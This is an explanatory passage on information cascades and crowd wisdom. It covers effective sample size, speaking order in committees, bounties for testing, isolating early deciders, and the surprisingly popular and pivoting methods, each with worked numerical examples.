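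Reports can converge without losing information. In the example, the hundredth report contains all 100 signals, equally weighted. An analyst who averages all 100 reports is only as accurate as someone with about 51 signals, because the early signals count again in every later report. If she is confident that everyone combined the evidence correctly, she should use only the last report.

The clearest evidence of influence comes from varying an early report at random, as Muchnik and his coauthors did with votes on comments. Suppose several groups of 100 people estimate the number of seats in turn, and each person after the first gives 80% weight to the average of the earlier reports and 20% to their own signal. An experimenter tosses a coin to set each group's first report at 1,800 or 2,100. Because later people copy, the first report determines 43% of the group's final average, so the averages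 of the two kinds of group will differ by about 128 seats. Chance differences in people's signals move each average by only about 26 seats.

Because the coin toss is unrelated to anything people know, only influence can explain a consistent difference of this kind. But the experiment can't detect an error that everyone already shared, such as a wrong figure from a guidebook. It also requires the experimenter to plant a false report, or to choose at random which real report people see first.

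### Estimating the effective sample size

If an analyst knows the right answers to similar past questions, she can measure how dependent the reports were without knowing why. The variance of a group's average is the variance of one report divided by the effective sample size, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\text{average squared error of one report}}{\text{average squared error of the group's average}}$$

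Suppose 20 people have estimated the number of seats in each of ten halls. Individual estimates typically missed by 300 seats, and the group's average typically missed by 150. The ratio of the squared errors, 300²/150², is 4, so the group's average was about as accurate as the average of four independent estimates. By the earlier formula for correlated reports, the 20 people's errors had an average correlation of about 0.21. With the same correlation, 100 people would be equivalent to only 4.6 independent ones.

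Ten halls are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the errors of the average are normally distributed and independent from hall to hall, the 95% confidence interval for the effective sample size runs from about 2 to 7. Asking more people about the same halls would hardly narrow it, because each hall gives only one error of the average. The analyst also has to assume that answers to the next question will depend on each other as much as these did. The estimate reflects shared evidence as well as copying, and her margin of error has to account for both.

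A single round of reports can't reveal the effective sample size. By the diversity prediction theorem, the ratio above becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx 1 + \frac{\text{diversity}}{\text{collective error}}$$

The reports show only the diversity of the estimates, which is not enough to work out the effective sample size. Suppose 20 estimates typically lie 30 seats from their average. The effective sample size is about 19 if the average of such a group typically misses the truth by 7 seats, but only about 1.1 if it typically misses by 100.

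### Write first, then talk

The simplest way to keep answers independent is to collect them all before showing anyone the others' answers, as the forecasting site Estimize did. People can still learn from each other by revising their answers afterwards. The organiser averages the first answers, and each person acts on her revised one. This method has few drawbacks when the answers are only reports, but it is much less useful when people act at different times and can't undo their actions, as with patients who accept or refuse a kidney.

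Many committees have their members speak in turn, and then the order matters. Suppose a chair's signal is right 80% of the time and each of four junior members has a signal that is right 70% of the time. Everyone wants the right decision, and the committee adopts the last speaker's view unless it votes in writing.

| Procedure | Committee is right |
|---|---|
| The chair speaks first | 80.0% |
| The chair speaks last | 83.7% |
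| All five write down their answers, and the majority wins | 86.3% |

If the chair speaks first, everyone follows her because her signal outweighs any one junior's. If she speaks last, as in the Sanhedrin's voting order, at least two juniors reveal their signals before she does. This recovers only part of the lost information, because juniors who hear one another can still start a cascade. If the chair were right 90% of the time, she would follow her own signal no matter when she spoke, and the order wouldn't matter.

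When people choose when to act, they may end up acting in the worst order, because well-informed people gain least from waiting. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Jianbo Zhang in which nobody knows how well informed the others are. Everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the others immediately copy her, so the whole group relies on a single signal.

### Sharing evidence and paying for it

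If people passed on all their evidence along with their choices, wrong cascades would not last in the binary model, but real conversations usually convey only part of that evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people often leave out reasons they heard from someone else, and that hearing a predecessor's signal is much like having a more precise signal yourself. More precise signals make wrong cascades rarer but don't eliminate them. Listeners also need to know where each reason came from, or they may count the same evidence several times.

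Paying people to agree with the majority gives them a reason to hide what they know. Paying them to be right isn't enough to prevent cascades, which form in the binary model even though everyone in it wants only to be right. Rewarding people for producing evidence that others can use helps the group.

Cheredina and Lukyanov study such a reward in their model of public tests. They give the example of firms that use the same design of machine and decide in turn whether to replace it. A test can prove that the design is faulty but not that it is sound. A firm that proves a fault receives a bounty, and everyone sees the result of every test.

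In the version below, faulty and sound designs are equally likely, and each firm's own signal is right two times in three. A test costs a fifth of what a firm gains by making the right decision. If the design is faulty, the test finds the fault half the time. The bounties are also measured relative to a firm's gain from the right decision.

| Bounty | Firms settle on keeping a faulty design | Firms settle on replacing a sound design | Average error |
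|---|---|---|---|
| No test available | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Testing reduces the average error at every bounty in the table, but it can make firms more likely to keep faulty machines. With a bounty of 0.25, firms stop testing once they have correctly settled on replacing a faulty design. With a bounty of 0.5, some of them keep testing for the money, and a few tests that miss the fault can lead later firms to keep the machines.

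Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that if the test is imperfect and costs something, the firms stop testing after finitely many attempts. By then, the firms have either found proof of a fault or entered a permanent cascade. In the paper's main example, described earlier, the test eliminates one kind of mistake, makes the other more common, and lowers the average error. Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that this holds however reliable people's own signals are. If signals are right three times in four, the average error falls from 19% to 7%.

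### How many people should decide alone?

When people can't revise their choices, the group can still gain if some of them decide without seeing what others did. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, evaluated forcing some people to decide early, both for a social planner and for a firm selling a product. On this account, a firm may run promotions to try to overcome the information externality.

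In the binary model with signals that are right 70% of the time, a queue of 100 people makes about 16 mistakes on average if everyone sees all the earlier choices. If the first 15 decide alone, the total falls to about 7. But most of those 15 are less accurate than they would have been if they had seen the earlier choices.

The number of people to isolate that minimises total mistakes grows slowly with the size of the group. It is about 15 in a queue of 100, 63 in a queue of 10,000 and 110 in a queue of a million. Each additional isolated person adds about the same number of mistakes on average, but the chance that the isolated people's majority is wrong shrinks roughly exponentially as their number grows.

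The isolated people can also be scattered through the queue instead of all coming first. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied this in *How fragile are information cascades?*, using an endless queue in which later people can't tell who was isolated. A wrong cascade eventually breaks as long as the isolated people don't become rare too quickly, because they rely on their own signals and so depart from it more often than they would from a right one. Otherwise the group may stay wrong forever. But if isolated people remain too common, their own mistakes keep the error rate high.

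The best compromise is for the person in position $t$ to act alone with a probability proportional to $1/t$. If signals are right 70% of the time, the formula of Peres and colleagues gives a probability of about $24/t$ for acting alone and about $7/t$ for making a mistake. The thousandth person would therefore act alone about 2.4% of the time and be wrong about 0.7% of the time. Nearly all the mistakes come from people who act alone.

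People lose more by deciding alone in some situations than in others. In *Value of History in Social Learning*, Sato and Shimizu (2025) define the *value of history* as what a person gains by seeing earlier choices as well as her own signal. They prove that this value can be greatest when each signal is either conclusive or worthless. Suppose 30% of people know the right answer, and everyone else knows nothing and takes the same default option, which is right half the time, unless they see someone choose differently. The tenth person is right 65% of the time on her own and almost 99% of the time if she sees the first nine choices.

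Isolation can also hide strong evidence from the group. Suppose a diner who has worked in both kitchens knows that A is better and goes there after seeing several people choose B. Everyone behind her can infer that she has strong evidence. If she hadn't seen the earlier choices, her choice would have looked like an ordinary hunch.

Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, call this the *overturning effect*. It works against the *responsiveness effect*, in which people who can't see others follow their own signals. They prove that no pattern of who sees whom is best for every kind of evidence. As long as the last person sees everyone, any pattern among the earlier people can maximize her accuracy for some starting beliefs and signals.

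They also work out a case in which some people have proof and the rest have ordinary signals. If the ordinary signals are right 70% of the time and the group has an odd number of members, their formulas give these results:

| Share of people with proof | Arrangement that makes the last person most accurate |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12% | Everyone before her decides alone |
| About 12% to 32% | In large groups, only some of the early people decide alone |
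| Above about 32% | Everyone sees all earlier choices |

In the middle row, the best number of isolated people eventually stops growing as the group gets larger. These arrangements maximise only the last person's accuracy, without counting the extra mistakes people make when they decide alone. A planner who counted everyone's mistakes would isolate fewer people.

An online platform can't easily force people to decide alone, but it can control what they learn. Copying is an especially serious problem when people can find out whether a product is good only if someone tries it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, work out how a planner should disclose earlier results to people who arrive one after another and choose among options with unknown rewards. Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, find that the best recommender system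 over-recommends a product to a fraction of its early users. Those users run a greater risk of a bad purchase so that later users can learn from their experience.

### People who ignore the crowd

Overconfident people may rely on their own information without anyone arranging it. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, used this to explain why overconfidence persists. Entrepreneurs who ignore the herd reveal their private information to their group, but they also make more mistakes and fail more often. The best share of entrepreneurs balances the benefit to the group against the harm to the entrepreneurs, and depends partly on the group's size.

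The degree of overconfidence also matters. Peres and colleagues note that in this model, a group may still get stuck in a wrong cascade if its entrepreneurs give the crowd some weight. The group is certain to learn the truth eventually only if the entrepreneurs ignore the crowd completely. But if everyone ignored the crowd, nobody would benefit from what the others revealed.

A dissenter's choice informs the others only if it depends on her evidence, as it does for the diner who has worked in both kitchens. A devil's advocate who opposes every majority would make the same choice whatever her signal, so her dissent is not evidence. If the others can't tell the two kinds of dissenter apart, the devil's advocate also makes dissent based on evidence less convincing. She may still help by asking for reasons, but the others then learn from the reasons and not from her dissent.

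### Asking people to predict the answers

An organiser who can't prevent people from sharing evidence can ask them a second question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, meaning the one that more people gave than the group predicted. In their best-known example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think it is because the city is large and famous. According to PsyPost, almost everyone expected others to say yes, but significantly fewer did, so "no" was the surprisingly popular answer.

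A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose diners vote on which of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and A is famous. If A is better, 80% of diners have evidence that favours A, but even if B is better, 60% do. Everyone knows these two percentages and starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be better. B is in fact better, so 60% of a large crowd vote for A, and the majority is wrong.

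Diners with evidence for A think there is a 57% chance that A is better, so they expect A to get 71% of the votes. Diners with evidence for B expect A to get 67%. The average prediction is about 70%, but A gets only 60%. B therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method chooses it. Each prediction lies between 60% and 80% because it is a weighted average of A's expected share if B is better (60%) and if A is better (80%). In a large enough crowd, A's actual share is close to one of those two figures, so the better restaurant gets more votes than predicted.

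In a small crowd, chance can reverse the result. If B is the better restaurant and 25 people vote, the method would be wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 85% for a simple majority. The method can also fail in a large crowd if people predict badly. If they expected only 55% of votes to go to A, the actual 60% would make A surprisingly popular.

The method also fails if people see others' votes before casting their own. In a cascade on A, nearly everyone votes for A and expects others to do the same, so neither answer is surprising. The method can correct for evidence that many people share, but it can't recover signals that never affected a vote.

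According to MIT, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It also made 22% to 24% fewer errors than two methods that used people's confidence in their answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* suggests using it for unique questions, such as decisions about artistic merit, because it doesn't need a record of past errors.

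Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, apply a similar idea to numerical estimates. In their method, *pivoting*, people give their own estimates and also predict the group's average. Suppose the hall has 1,950 seats, but everyone has read a guidebook that lists 1,750. Each person also has private evidence, which is as reliable as the guidebook and has errors independent of everyone else's. People give the two sources equal weight, so a large group's estimates average 1,850, which is too low because every estimate includes the guidebook's error.

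To predict the group's average, each person combines the guidebook figure with her best guess at the others' private evidence, which is her own estimate. These predictions average 1,800, closer to the guidebook figure than the average estimate of 1,850. The 50-seat difference shows that the shared evidence has pulled the estimates down. Pivoting moves the average estimate away from the predictions, and moving it by the same 50 seats gives 1,900. Someone who knew that private evidence made up half of each estimate could divide the 50 seats by one half and add the resulting 100 to 1,850, recovering 1,950 exactly.

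Pivoting works only if people know which evidence they share. If they assume that everyone else thinks as they do, their predictions of others' estimates will match their own estimates, and pivoting will change nothing. If their predictions are wrong for some other reason, pivoting may move the average away from the truth. It also increases the weight on private evidence, so the group must be large enough for private errors to cancel. It can't correct a bias common to everyone's private evidence.
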